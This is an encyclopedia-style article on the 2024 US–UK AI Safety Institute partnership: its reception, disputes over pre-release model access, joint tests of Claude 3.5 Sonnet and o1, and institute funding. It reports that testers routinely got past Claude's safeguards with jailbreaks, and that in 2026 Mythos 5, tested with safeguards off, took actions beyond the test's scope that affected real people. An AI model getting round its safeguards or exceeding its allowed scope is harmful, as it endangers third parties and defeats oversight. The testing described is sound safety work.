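# Public reception and early criticism of the US–UK AI Safety Institute partnership

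## What the two governments agreed and who welcomed it

On 1 April 2024 the United Kingdom and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Such a memorandum states what governments intend to do together and normally creates no legal duties. Under this one, two new public bodies, the UK AI Safety Institute and the US AI Safety Institute, would develop shared tests for the most advanced AI models. The BBC, in *AI Safety*, called the memorandum the first bilateral agreement of its kind. Ministers, some safety advocates and parts of the technology industry welcomed it. Sceptics doubted that companies would let the institutes examine their models, that the institutes had enough money, and that tests without legal backing would make AI safer.

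Specialists call such tests evaluations, meaning structured examinations of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it makes a cyberattack easier or can deceive the people operating it. The two governments cared most about "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, though the term has no agreed definition. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave two reasons for a state to run evaluations itself. The first was that most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, and outsiders could not verify the results. The second was that tests touching on national security require sensitive knowledge that only governments hold.

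Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the UK institute on 2 November 2023. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, it grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team the government had begun to assemble earlier that year. Under its founding paper, the institute would evaluate advanced AI systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between governments, companies and researchers. According to the same paper, the institute "is not a regulator" and would neither declare a system safe nor take responsibility for a decision to release one.

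The American institute dates from the same week. The US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) placed it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards agency. It was to help develop standards for testing AI models and provide researchers with places to run tests. It started more slowly than its British counterpart. Computing's *UK and USA sign joint agreement on AI safety* described it as not yet operational when the memorandum appeared, and two weeks later the law firm Faegre Drinker's *UK and US Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* (2024) still described it as "in its initial stages". The British institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June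 2025.

Both launches coincided with the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the second day, leaders from ten countries and the European Union met the main AI developers and agreed to collaborate on testing new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that session, also lists what the governments would plan among themselves: best practice, staff secondments, joint research and, in time, shared testing methods and standards. Much of the 2024 memorandum is a two-country version of that list. The ministers who signed it also tied it to earlier commitments. At Bletchley, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had promised a formal partnership, and in *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo* she called the signing the culmination of that promise. Michelle Donelan, the UK Secretary of State for Science,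 Innovation and Technology, told TIME that the memorandum "puts meat on the bones" of cooperation the two countries had already announced.

### The published summary

Commentators who praised or criticised the partnership in the first days were working from two short documents, which contained an outline of the agreement and some ministerial quotations. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) "summarises key elements" of the memorandum. The other document was a press release, which the two governments issued in nearly identical versions: the UK government's *UK & United States announce partnership on science of AI safety* (2024) and the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*.

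The main item in the summary is a shared approach to evaluations, including their "underpinning methodologies, infrastructures and processes". In practice, the two institutes would agree on how testers question a model and score its answers, what software and computers they use, and the order of the work. Each institute could then read and check the other's results.

The institutes also intended to carry out at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model. This is the only item with a number, so it is the easiest for an outsider to check later. The aim was modest, because testing a publicly accessible model would not require a company to hand over anything unreleased.

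The institutes would also do joint research to advance scientific knowledge of frontier models and to support "sociotechnical policy alignment", meaning policy that takes account of both the technology and its social effects. They would only "explore" staff exchanges. They would share information across all their activities, but "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". The mention of contracts may matter a good deal, since a company that lets one institute examine a model can set terms on who else sees the results.

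Finally, the two governments would seek similar arrangements with other countries and work with them on international standards for testing. The partners "remain committed" to developing such collaborations, which is slightly stronger than "intend", the verb used almost everywhere else.

Officials described the agreement less carefully elsewhere. In the summary, the institutes would "explore" exchanges, but the subheading of the press release listed exchanges among the ways they would develop shared capabilities. The UK AI Safety Institute's one-sentence notice, *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, also promises to "share model access", a phrase missing from the summary. If this reflects a term of the memorandum, it is important, because an institute that had obtained an unreleased model could then give its partner access. But a few words in a website notice are weak evidence of such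 a term. When Donelan reported to MPs on 16 April, in the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), she kept to the activities in the summary and did not mention model access.

### The case for testing together

In support of the partnership, Donelan told TIME that "AI does not respect geographical boundaries." A company can offer the same model in both countries on the same day, so a dangerous capability that British testers miss also puts Americans at risk. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, also welcomed the agreement. In its *Statement on the April 2024 US-UK AI Safety Agreement* (2024), executive director Jason Green-Lowe praised the two governments for "pooling resources and expertise" against risks of still unknown size.

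Nigel Shadbolt, a professor at the University of Oxford, reached the same conclusion although he was less worried about the danger. He told the BBC that people could turn AI into a weapon, as they had done with chemistry, biology and nuclear science, and that efforts to get the "great AI powers" to research the dangers deserved support. He also thought that fears of AI threatening humanity's existence were "sometimes a bit overblown". His position shows that the case for joint testing does not depend on those fears, its most disputed premise, because misuse by criminals or hostile states is also a reason for the two countries to test AI together.

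Nearly all the leading AI companies were American, but the British institute was further along than its US counterpart. Donelan told TIME that Washington could "lean on us a little bit" while it built up its own institute, because the British one was "up and running". Britain stood to gain influence over companies outside its jurisdiction. SiliconANGLE, in *US and UK governments agree deal to collaborate on AI safety testing* (2024), reported from Donelan's interview with the *Financial Times* that she thought American expertise was essential to understanding the risks. She also thought the US government was better placed to make the companies keep their safety commitments.

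Industry observers saw the same division of strengths. Kevin Cochrane, chief marketing officer of the cloud computing company Vultr, pointed to British specialists and American companies, and called the agreement "much more than a simple marriage of convenience" in Capacity's *Reaction*. Wooden (2024), in *US and UK look to get on the same page*, wrote that British ambitions "ring a little hollow" when a few large US companies are doing most of the work. He saw this as a reason for closer collaboration with the United States.

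The US government's actual influence is harder to judge. According to the US Department of Commerce, Raimondo had helped to secure voluntary safety commitments from leading American companies in July 2023. That is fair evidence that the government could get the companies to make promises, but not that it could make them keep those promises, since the commitments were voluntary.

SiliconANGLE reported that Donelan also compared the partnership to the one between Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the National Security Agency (NSA), its American counterpart. The two agencies often work together on intelligence and national security. The comparison fits evaluations that involve secrets, for instance about biological weapons, because an institute will share such material only with a partner it trusts. It fits less well on access, because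 intelligence agencies collect much of their material themselves. The UK government acknowledged in the founding paper that its institute's evaluations "will depend on access to frontier AI systems", and those systems belonged to companies.

Raimondo said in the US Department of Commerce press release that, by collaborating, the institutes would understand AI systems better, "conduct more robust evaluations, and issue more rigorous guidance". She did not explain how, but a second team that repeats a test can find mistakes in it, and a result that both teams obtain deserves more confidence than a result from one. There was also some urgency, as Donelan expected the next generation of models within a year and thought they "could be complete game-changers".

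The partnership appealed to businesses because it could lead to more consistent requirements. Sarah Cameron, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, called it "a very positive next step" and said that developers and users of AI face a "complex and sometimes conflicting web of requirements" across borders. Her colleague Cerys Wyn Davies reported that companies operating internationally wanted governments to settle on consistent rules. Common methods could save a developer from preparing one model for two different sets of tests, and save the governments from designing the same test twice. But in April 2024 neither institute could oblige a company to take a test, so developers did not yet face conflicting demands from the two institutes. The benefit would come later, if the institutes' methods developed into standards that other bodies adopted.

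Finally, supporters argued that the two countries could start something larger. Donelan expected the UK and the US to be the driving force in "what will become a network of institutes eventually", and Green-Lowe thought they had set a precedent for international cooperation. Japan had announced its own institute in February, and Science|Business reported that the European Commission would set out plans for cooperation between its AI Office and the US institute at a meeting in Leuven on 4 and 5 April. Both suggest that there was demand for wider cooperation, but neither can count as an effect of the memorandum, since Japan's announcement came before it and the Leuven meeting followed only days after.

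### How far the support went

Some of the warmest reactions had little to do with what the two governments had agreed. TNW (The Next Web) reported "positive reactions across the European industry" in *UK, US strike landmark deal on AI safety testing*, and quoted one investor and one founder. The investor, Ekaterina Almasque of the venture capital firm OpenOcean, thought the collaboration was a significant step forward for AI start-ups and gave them a useful framework for dealing with problems such as finding ethical training data at a reasonable cost. The published summary does not cover training data, and few start-ups build frontier models. Cochrane likewise told Capacity that the agreement gave companies' security chiefs a framework for the safe use of personal data, which the summary does not cover either. Both comments show goodwill towards the idea of cooperation but are poor guides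 to the merits of this agreement.

Green-Lowe supported the partnership just as fully and kept closer to the text, but he too went beyond it. He said that governments have a responsibility to ensure that "rigorous safety testing" comes before deployment. The two institutes could contribute to that, but nothing in the summary would stop a company from releasing a model that neither had seen.

Other supporters had reservations. Cameron noted that the memorandum covered only the most advanced models, and said businesses would also benefit from international cooperation on standards for the many other AI systems already in use or under development. She wanted the UK, the US and the EU to work together "rather than just in distinct EU-US or UK-US initiatives". Andy Thurai, an analyst at Constellation Research, also preferred a three-way effort. He told SiliconANGLE that the agreement was a good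 start, but that "not enough is being done". He said AI companies were in an arms race to build bigger and faster models, and few people were willing to pay for responsible ones. Because his complaint is about the companies' incentives, it would still apply even if the institutes carried out every item in the summary.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, the founder quoted by TNW, was chief executive of Iris.ai, which makes a research assistant for scientists. She saw the partnership as key to governance that keeps up with what AI can do, but warned that leaving out other stakeholders "raises the risk of fragmented approaches taking hold across major regions". She argued that European companies had experience and risk assessments that should inform international standards. The governments' plan for similar agreements with other countries only partly addresses her concern, since a series of two-way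 agreements could still produce several different ways of testing. The Commission raised no objection, and a spokesperson told Science|Business that the EU welcomed cooperation among democracies and was in close contact with the UK on AI safety.

A simpler criticism was that there was little to assess. GZERO Media, in *The US, UK forge truce on AI*, observed that the two countries "haven't divulged how exactly they'll cooperate", apart from the plan to test at least one public model together. Wooden found the announcement "light on details" and assumed that more would follow. They were right about the published text. The summary gives no dates, budget or staff numbers. It does not name the model for the joint exercise, and it leaves open whether the institutes would publish their findings.

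### The large AI companies

Neither government's press release quotes any of the companies whose models the institutes most wanted to test. The reports by the BBC, TIME, SiliconANGLE, TNW and Capacity include no statement on the memorandum from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Meta, though one of the companies may have commented elsewhere.

Executives from five technology companies had welcomed the UK institute at its launch in November 2023. In the UK government announcement, Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "poised to make important contributions" to the measurement of risks, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic looked forward to "partnering closely" with it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Nick Clegg of Meta made similar statements. They were endorsing the UK institute five months before the US–UK memorandum, so their statements are weak evidence of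 support for what the two institutes later agreed to share with each other.

Anthropic had published its own views on testing on 25 March, a week before the signing, and Campus Technology covered them alongside the agreement in *U.S. and U.K. to Collaborate on AI Safety Testing Frameworks*. Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) called for independent bodies to test the largest AI systems in two stages. The first would be a fast automated check that covered a wide range of risks and erred on the side of raising false alarms. Any model that raised concern would then go through a slower examination, probably with human experts trying to draw out the dangerous behaviour.

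Anthropic's post came before the memorandum, but the two overlap. Anthropic wanted countries to develop shared standards and to experiment with mutual recognition, under which one country accepts the results of another's tests. It suggested national security as an area where governments were well placed to do the testing, and urged more funding for NIST and the US institute. It went further than the two governments in expecting that some form of outside testing would eventually become a legal requirement for releasing AI models widely. Its own safety policy already committed it to test its models before release, but the company considered such testing "insufficient" because it relied on decisions made by single private companies.

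## Whether companies would let the institutes test their models

When Anthropic called for outside testing, it did not specify how much of a model testers would see, or when. Testers can use a public model as any customer can, or download its files if the developer has published them. They can also be given access before release, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send text to another and receive answers. Testers who use an API can see how a model behaves but not how the company made it. Deeper access would add the training data, internal documents or the model's weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training that determine how the model responds.

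Safeguards also affect how much testers can learn. A model that refuses to discuss weapons may still have knowledge about them, and testers who cannot switch off the refusals must spend time working around them. According to the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, DeepMind let outside testing groups turn its safety filters down or off.

The memorandum secured only public access, since the UK government summary promised a joint test on a public model. The UK AI Safety Institute also spoke of sharing "model access", but it could share only what companies had already granted.

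NIST reported that in October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes jointly tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. They used three existing sets of questions, which covered mathematics, reading comprehension and performance in fourteen languages. The institutes acknowledged that some of these tests were probably too easy for current models, but they mainly wanted to learn how to run tests together.

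### The sceptics' argument

Sceptics cared more about access to unreleased models, because a developer can still fix a fault or delay the launch. After release, people may already be misusing the model, and nobody can recall files that the public has downloaded. But access before release depended on the company's goodwill, and the sceptics expected companies to stop cooperating when testing became costly.

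The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit concerned with severe risks from AI, argued in its newsletter in spring 2024 that developers feel pressure to keep up with competitors at the expense of safety, even if they believe the danger is real. It also reported that people inside the companies worried that testing might leak trade secrets or slow down releases.

The argument is plausible but leaves out how testing can benefit a company. A government team can have knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks that the developer lacks, and the company can tell customers that its model was tested. Whether these benefits outweigh a delay probably varies by launch, so the argument gives reason to expect that companies will sometimes refuse testing, but not that they will always refuse.

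### What the companies had promised at Bletchley

Critics in 2024 went further and accused companies of breaking a promise. They had some grounds for thinking one had been made. At the Bletchley summit, Sunak announced that governments and AI companies had agreed to cooperate on safety tests of new models before their release. The UK government (2023) said in a press release that countries and companies had agreed a "ground-breaking plan" on safety testing. Donelan later told a House of Commons committee that Britain had secured a "landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing". *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, a news report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, named nine companies that had agreed to arrangements for government tests before and after release.

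The statement from the summit session, as published by the UK government, is much looser. Companies and governments recognised the importance of working together on testing and expressed a "shared ambition" to put the results of the session into practice. No company committed to handing over a model, and the text sets no dates or minimum period for testing. It makes developers responsible for devising and conducting safety tests but does not require them to give the UK institute access.

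It also links each government's role to where a developer is based. Governments recognised that they had a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries". They planned to share the results, where safe and appropriate, with countries where companies would offer those models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were American, so they could have argued that they owed the US institute a test and Britain only the results. That argument would have been weak in practice in spring 2024, because the US institute was barely operating.

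### The controversy of spring 2024

The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share their models with the UK institute before release. Only Google DeepMind, based in London, had done so. Anthropic had released Claude 3, which the newsletter called the most powerful publicly available language model, without giving the institute time to test it. The newsletter concluded that companies "should not be trusted" to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests.

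Not all of the companies' replies fit that explanation. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised a practical objection, calling pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". According to the newsletter, a Meta spokesperson argued that Meta, as an American company, should have to comply only with American regulations. The newsletter replied that the United States had signed an agreement with Britain to cooperate on testing. But that agreement was between the two governments, and its published summary did not require Meta to deal with the British one.

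On 17 May, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that researches the effects of data and AI on society, made a similar charge in *Safety first?* (2024). It wrote that three of the four major developers had not given the UK AI Safety Institute the pre-release access it had requested. It added that, before the summit, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had committed to provide such access. That list does not include Meta, which the newsletter had accused of failing to keep its commitment, so the critics disagreed about what each company had promised.

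The Ada Lovelace Institute also doubted how much the UK institute could learn from the access it did get. Testers usually worked through an API and could not examine the training data, which made it hard to judge whether a model had unforeseen capabilities. The Ada Lovelace Institute also warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which the UK institute tests one version of a model and the company puts a different one into its products. This could happen without any deception, because small changes to a product can have unpredictable effects on the model's behaviour and may override its safety features.

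The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, published on 28 May 2024, that a lack of access to unreleased models would, "if true", undermine the institute's mission. It noted that when MPs asked Donelan in April, she had not confirmed which models the institute would test before release. The committee wanted the government to list the models it had tested, summarise the findings and say whether developers had made or refused any changes. It also wanted the government to name any company that had refused access and publish the company's reasons.

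The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote of a "reported agreement" at Bletchley, but its press release, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, dropped the word "reported". In the release, the committee's chair, Greg Clark, said the summit had produced an agreement that developers "would submit new models" to the institute, a claim the published statement does not support.

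The newsletter, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the committee all relied on press reporting for the claim about access, and the newsletter and the committee cited the same April Politico article, so their agreement adds little to the evidence. There was also some evidence against the claim, because the UK AI Safety Institute had said in a February progress report that it had begun pre-deployment testing on advanced systems. But that would have been true even if only one company was cooperating.

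Readers discussing the newsletter in an online forum asked whether any precise commitment existed. One suspected that the supposed agreement was only the statement from the summit session. Another thought the companies had probably made some kind of verbal agreement and broken its spirit, but that it would be wrong to accuse them of violating a written commitment. This commenter found it telling that the companies had not disputed the agreement when reporters asked. The newsletter's author then revised the opening to describe the evidence more clearly.

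A forum writer claimed to have heard privately, from unnamed people at the UK institute and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, that the press account was very wrong and that DeepMind was not the only company sharing models. This is hearsay, but it could be true, because companies keep unreleased models secret and the institute could hardly have corrected the story without revealing what it was testing. The published record therefore did not fully support the critics' charge of a broken promise. They had better evidence for their complaint that outsiders could not tell which companies were cooperating.

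### The agreements and joint tests of 2024

Access improved within months. On 29 August 2024, the US institute signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, as NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their release. The institute also planned to work closely with its British partner to give the companies feedback on safety improvements. The agreements covered only two developers, but they explicitly mentioned pre-release access, which the published summary of the US–UK memorandum did not.

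The two institutes then jointly tested two models before their release. One was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October. According to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the teams tested its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and tried to get round its safeguards. The other was OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested the same three abilities but not its safeguards. They gave each company their findings before release.

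In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent that could run commands and use software tools over many steps. The table gives some of the results, alongside the best score among the older or rival models the same institute tested for comparison.

| Model | Institute and test | Score | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | US: 40 public cybersecurity challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
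| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | UK: cybersecurity tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | US: improving other AI models, where 100% is the best human improvement | 57% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | UK: software engineering tasks | 66% | 64% |
| o1 | US: 40 public cybersecurity challenges, solved at least once in ten attempts | 45% | 35% |
| o1 | UK: cybersecurity tasks at "apprentice" level, solved at least once in ten attempts | 46% | 46% |

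Most of the differences were modest, and the institutes warned that smaller ones might fall within the margin of error. The results on safeguards were more worrying. Both teams attacked Claude with "jailbreaks", prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The US team got past the safeguards in most cases using publicly known jailbreaks. The British team, which also used some of its own, could do so routinely.

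In biology, the US team found that Claude scored well below human experts on most research questions, but sometimes exceeded them when it could use specialist software. The UK institute did not publish its biology results, so outsiders could not compare them with the US results.

MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) put "joint" in quotation marks because the teams ran "separate but complementary" tests of Claude. Of the 47 cybersecurity challenges in the British set, 32 were private, while the American set was entirely public. On o1, the institutes helped each other with methods and interpretation, but neither just repeated the other's work. The tests therefore provided less of the benefit that supporters had expected from having a second team check the first. The finding on safeguards came closest to such a check, because both teams reached it independently.

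The tests addressed part of the criticism from spring, since two of the companies accused of withholding models had now submitted them for government testing before release. But both reports say the institutes had access for a limited period, and the institutes wrote that more time would have allowed clearer or broader conclusions. The methods they described for o1 also relied on the model's inputs and outputs, so the Ada Lovelace Institute's complaint about training data still applied.

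The o1 test also shows that the version tested can differ from the version released. The institutes received an early version without all the protections that OpenAI planned for the public one. Having fewer protections can make it easier to measure a model's dangerous abilities, but the test provided little evidence about whether the final protections worked. The early version also had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers, and the institutes acknowledged that a version better suited to tools might score higher. US AISI and UK AISI disclosed all this, but the results could not show how safe the public version was.

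### Gemini 2.5 Pro and official secrecy

In August 2025, the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind, the company with the best reputation for cooperation, of violating international pledges on safe development. They objected that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March without details of its safety testing. Google DeepMind told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK institute, but only after the release.

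Google, reportedly the only company to give pre-release access in 2024, did not give it for a major model a year later. This supports the sceptics' view that voluntary access is unreliable, although it does not show why Google waited. The change did not last, judging by a January 2026 question in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The MP or peer, who was asking about access to other companies' models, assumed that the institute had received Google's later model, Gemini 3, before release.

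The question was whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Kanishka Narayan, the responsible minister, replied that the government did not give "a running commentary" on the models it was testing. A few months earlier, he had said in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the institute had tested more than 30 models since November 2023, both before and after release. Without a breakdown, the total doesn't show how often companies gave access in time for testing before release. Narayan's refusal to comment also left the committee's 2024 request for names unmet.

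### The interruption of September 2026

Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported that by July 2026 the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The most serious loss of access came in September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the UK institute. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, described this as the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's models.

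The institute had previously been given more access than an ordinary customer gets, testing Mythos 5 with Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards switched off, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. The institute published a report on these actions in August. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, it said that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to expand access to partners at home and abroad. It did not cite the incident as a reason for limiting access.

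On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a senior administration official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official added that the companies were American and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day.

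The request became public two days after Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The UK institute can test a model as a customer once it is on general sale, though too late to influence the release. It could not do this with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had limited the model to American organisations.

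The administration then reportedly changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cited a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration. This was 17 days after the request was first reported. The interruption may have lasted longer, since Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 by 9 September. The reversal allowed companies to share models but did not require them to.

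In 2024 the Center for AI Safety and the Ada Lovelace Institute were right to doubt that the institutes could rely on access to models, but both worried about companies putting their own interests first. Neither considered that the partner government might ask a willing company to stop sharing its models. There were hints of this at the time. The Bletchley statement had given the leading role to the government of the country where a model was developed, and Meta had already argued that it answered only to Washington. Donelan had counted American influence over the companies as an advantage for Britain, but in September 2026 the White House used that influence to keep models from British testers.

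Access was voluntary, so the companies could easily do as the White House asked without breaking any British testing requirement. The Ada Lovelace Institute had proposed a law to compel access, but such a law might have left a company with contradictory instructions from two governments, one of which had jurisdiction over its headquarters.

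## Whether the institutes had enough money

An institute that obtains a model still needs people and computers to test it. TIME reported in April 2024 that Britain had committed £100 million ($125 million) to its institute and the United States only $10 million so far, although almost all the leading AI companies were American. The two sums are not directly comparable because they cover different periods and kinds of funding.

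### What the comparison measured

The institute's founding paper describes the British figure of £100 million as an "initial" investment in its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had announced in April 2023. The taskforce also looked for uses of AI in public services and worked to strengthen British AI capabilities. The science ministry kept that work when the taskforce became the institute, so some of the £100 million may have paid for things other than safety testing. The government also promised to repeat the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade if the institute still needed it, so the £100 million was not a one-year budget or the whole commitment.

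Congress let NIST spend "up to" $10 million on the American institute in fiscal year 2024, which ran from October 2023 to September 2024, according to FedScoop's *NSF, NIST appropriations cuts met with disappointment as Biden seeks increases*. The money had to come out of NIST's existing appropriation, although a bipartisan group of lawmakers had wanted an extra $10 million. A Democratic staff member of the House science committee warned that other research at NIST could face cuts as a result. Congress passed the bill in March, more than five months into the fiscal year.

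If the British government spread its £100 million evenly over the two financial years to March 2025, it spent about £50 million a year, or $62.5 million at TIME's exchange rate. The ratio then falls to roughly 6 to 1. The even split is an assumption, but the government later budgeted £66 million for 2025–26, so £50 million is probably not a large overestimate.

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the non-profit Humane Intelligence, gave VentureBeat a much lower estimate of British funding in February 2024: $100 million, or $10 million a year, which would have made the two budgets equal. Neither the founding paper nor the later budget supports that figure. But she was right to call the American institute an "unfunded mandate", because Congress had not yet given it any money.

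Donelan rejected the suggestion that the US was not contributing its share. She told TIME that the $10 million was not a fair measure because the US government was also using "the wealth of expertise across government that already exists". Center for AI Policy's *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024) gives this some support, noting that the White House wanted $37 million for the National Nuclear Security Administration, partly to assess how people could misuse AI. But the British institute could also call on defence and national security specialists, and it had priority access to publicly funded supercomputers. Counting help from the rest of government raises both totals, so it does not show that the gap was smaller than it looked.

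In September 2024, the Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* extended the comparison to the EU, Canada and Singapore. The United States came last in total funding announced, but was "middling at best" on a yearly basis. The EU had not said how long its initial budget would last, so the Center for AI Policy assumed five years. A shorter period would raise the EU's yearly figure. The comparison left out France and Japan because they had not announced budgets.

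The Center for AI Policy also compared each institute's funding with private AI investment in its country, which made the American institute look even smaller. Investment is only a rough guide to testing costs, since evaluating a model costs about the same wherever its developer raised money. However, countries with more investment tend to produce more models, and most of the models the two institutes wanted to test were American.

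### Specialists, computers and leaking roofs

What $10 million could buy is more informative than the ratio. To find out what a model can do, testers experiment with the software and tools around it. They then read long records of its work to see whether it solved a problem properly or found a way round it. This work requires specialists whom private companies also want to hire.

In 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that each specialist would cost the government about $350,000 a year, assuming a salary of $195,200 plus overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for fewer than thirty specialists, even if none of it went to computing. IFP added that the most senior researchers would need higher salaries. It put computing at only 8% of the cost of staff and overheads.

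Kevin Cochrane, whose company Vultr sells cloud computing, told Capacity that the amounts were "a bit of a red herring". He thought members with the right expertise mattered more than "an arbitrary number of experts". IFP's estimate supports his emphasis on people, but it also implies that money matters, because the right people are expensive to hire.

The joint tests of late 2024 also partly support him, since the US institute examined two frontier models on its small budget. But all its cybersecurity challenges in those tests were public, while most of the British institute's challenges for Claude were private. Private challenges take work to build, and their answers are less likely to be in a model's training data. The US institute may have had other reasons for using public challenges, but a team with little money would probably have made the same choice.

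Even the politicians who obtained the $10 million regarded it as a beginning. In a letter of 5 January 2024 (US Senate, 2024), senators Todd Young, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Maria Cantwell requested that sum as "initial funding". They expected it to pay for experts in evaluation and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and to support testing environments, a joint research centre and a consortium of outside organisations. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, called the money "a strong down payment" in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*.

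NIST had little to spare for the institute because Congress had cut NIST's overall budget. NIST's *President's FY 2024 Budget Request To Congress* put the 2023 total at $1,627.3 million. In 2024 NIST received $1,460.0 million, a fall of just over 10%, although FedScoop reported nearly 12%. Both totals include earmarks, money that Congress reserves for particular projects, many of them outside NIST. The Computing Research Association's *FY24 Budget Update* (2024) put the cut at 8% without earmarks.

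NIST's main research account fell by less than 4%, from $890 million to $857 million, and a Senate Republican aide told FedScoop that it was still larger than in 2022. The headline figure therefore overstates the loss to research. But the cut came just after President Biden's executive order on AI had given NIST many new tasks.

Laurie Locascio, then director of NIST, told the House science committee on 22 May 2024 that the agency had frozen hiring, reduced its number of students and postdoctoral researchers, and cut back some programmes (Taylor 2024, *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges*). The committee's Republican chair, Frank Lucas, worried that the new AI duties would distract NIST from its core work.

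Axios' *House GOP budget proposals fall short for tech agencies* (2024) reported that the students and researchers who had to leave worked on electric vehicle, clinical and biological standards, so the losses Locascio described were not in AI. She also said NIST was on track to meet all its deadlines under the executive order, but she expected it to be "very, very tough" to continue without more money for the institute. House Republicans were then proposing a further 6% cut. FedScoop's *NIST would ‘have to consider’ workforce reductions if appropriations cut goes through* reported that when the committee asked whether this would mean losing staff, Locascio replied that NIST would "have to consider that".

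NIST's buildings were also in poor condition. Locascio (2024), in *Examining NIST's Priorities for 2025 and Beyond*, cited an estimate that about 63% of NIST's research facilities did not meet federal standards. Roof leaks had destroyed microscopes worth millions of dollars, and power failures had damaged equipment at a laboratory in Boulder, Colorado. Langevin (2024), in *NIST Needs an Independent Foundation*, also reported black mould.

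Leaks and power failures disrupt testing a model over the internet less than they disrupt physics experiments with delicate instruments. The bigger problem for the institute was probably competing with facilities for money. Locascio sought $311.5 million for facilities in fiscal 2025, about six times the $50.0 million she sought for AI.

### The campaign for $47.7 million

Of that $50.0 million, $47.7 million was an increase NIST had requested for AI research, standards and testing. Supporters sometimes described the money as the institute's own budget. The Center for AI Policy, for example, welcomed "$50 million for the US AI Safety Institute", while arguing that much more was needed. But Locascio testified that the money would cover both the institute and NIST's wider duties under the executive order, so the institute might have received only part of it even if Congress had granted the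 full amount.

On 23 April 2024, three weeks after the memorandum, more than 80 organisations urged Congress in a letter to grant the request, which they rounded to $48 million. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) organised the letter with Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for AI Safety, the consumer group Public Knowledge and BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade association. The signatories included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Palantir, as well as the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and several universities.

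This group was much broader than the organisations worried about catastrophic risk, and it included a company whose models the institute wanted to test. But NIST also writes voluntary standards that help companies sell their products, so a company could want NIST to have more money without caring much about tests of frontier models. Anthropic, Google and Meta did not sign, though Anthropic had called for $15 million for NIST's AI work in April 2023 and joined a similar appeal in May 2025.

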